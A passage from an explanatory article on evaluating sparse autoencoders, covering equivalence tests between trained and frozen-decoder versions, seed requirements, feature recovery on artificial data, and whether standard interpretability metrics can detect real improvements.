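With each test at the 0.05 level, this is the same as requiring the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −m and m. The intervals below use the published means and standard deviations for the two closest comparisons in the BatchTopK table.

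| Comparison | Trained minus frozen | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, frozen decoder | 0.029 | −0.011 to 0.069 |
| Causal editing, soft-frozen decoder | −0.008 | −0.086 to 0.070 |

Neither comparison shows equivalence with a margin of 0.03. The probing result would show it only with a margin of about 0.07, nearly a third of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing. A researcher who claims only that training brings no worthwhile gain needs just the test against "better by at least m", but both intervals reach about 0.07 on that side too, so neither result supports this weaker claim with a margin of 0.03.

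More seeds would narrow the intervals. If the true difference were zero and the margin 0.03, a study would need about ten seeds per autoencoder for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence on probing, and nearly 40 on editing. Each training run took about 12 hours on one processor, so the probing study would take about ten days and the editing study more than five weeks. For automated interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 features from a single run of each autoencoder, which gives no information about variation between runs.

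Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing the equivalence margin on the smallest effect of interest. That effect is distinct from measurement noise, which Chanin estimated by scoring one autoencoder five times with different random seeds. Two single scores had to differ by 0.035 on single-feature probing, 0.016 on automated interpretability and 0.004 on causal editing for the difference to be reliable. These thresholds don't include variation between training runs. When Chanin trained four similar autoencoders with three seeds each, a different one scored highest on single-feature probing with each seed.

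The gap of 0.03 between trained and frozen autoencoders also looks modest next to what a better design can achieve. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that changing how the encoder scores its inputs raised the single-feature probing score from 0.667 to 0.808, averaged over three seeds, a gain of 0.14. Since the probing score has room to rise, a ceiling on the metric cannot explain why the trained and frozen autoencoders got similar scores.

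### When the true features are known

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data, where the true features are known and no random baseline is needed. They created 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as features, and added up about 20 of them for each data point. Some features occurred far more often than others, as in real networks. They counted a feature as recovered if one of the autoencoder's decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

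BatchTopK recovered 297 features (9 per cent) and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature, recovered 225 (7 per cent). Each explained 71 per cent of the variance. They recovered almost entirely the most frequent features. When all features were equally common, each design recovered only three of the 3,200 but still explained 67 per cent of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

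Three of the four designs fell between 7 and 9 per cent. The exception was TopK, which keeps a fixed number of active features for every data point. On a second artificial benchmark, with 20 active features, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others. On real activations, however, partly frozen TopK autoencoders again came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success is an artefact of the artificial data. Alternatively, TopK may find more true features in real networks too, but the standard scores do not reflect this.

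Recovering 9 per cent of the features is poor, but far better than chance. Cosines between random directions in 100 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.1, so 3,200 random directions would almost certainly recover none of the features. The task is also difficult because, with 20 features active at once, the overlap between directions can make some inactive features look stronger than active ones. TopK's result shows that a design can do better despite this.

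### A failed metric or a failed method

When a trained and a partly random autoencoder get the same score, the trained one may be no better, or it may be better in a way the score does not measure. Other measurements can help to decide which. Explained variance, for example, is 0.85 for the trained autoencoder and 0.57 for the one with a frozen decoder. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a wider gap on Tessera, a set of numerical descriptions of places on Earth. With 16 active features, the frozen-decoder version left 47 per cent of the variation unexplained, and the trained one left 8.4 per cent.

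Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that training on more data changed the features substantially, though most standard scores hardly reflected this. They compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. The share of features that closely matched a feature in the 500-million-token version rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. Probing and reconstruction scores stayed close to those of the 500-million-token version, and several other scores rose and fell without a clear trend.

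Researchers can also check a metric against known features, as Chanin did with 35 autoencoders trained on artificial data. Single-feature probing scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how well the autoencoders recovered the true features, when the probe's targets were features the autoencoder had room to represent. Probing can therefore help to rank trained autoencoders, even though partly random ones also score well on it. A benchmark for removing spurious correlations failed this check, because a perfect autoencoder built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

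The low recovery on artificial data is evidence against the method itself, at least for three designs and data of that kind. The comparisons with frozen autoencoders are mainly evidence about the metrics, and Korznikov and colleagues have moved towards that view. In February 2026 they concluded that sparse autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The conference abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same three comparisons but concludes only that current metrics cannot establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

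They now recommend that anyone who proposes a new design train all three frozen versions alongside it, use several seeds where possible, and judge the gap on each metric separately. They do not say how large a gap must be to count as an improvement, so one team could call a gap of 0.03 a match and another an improvement.
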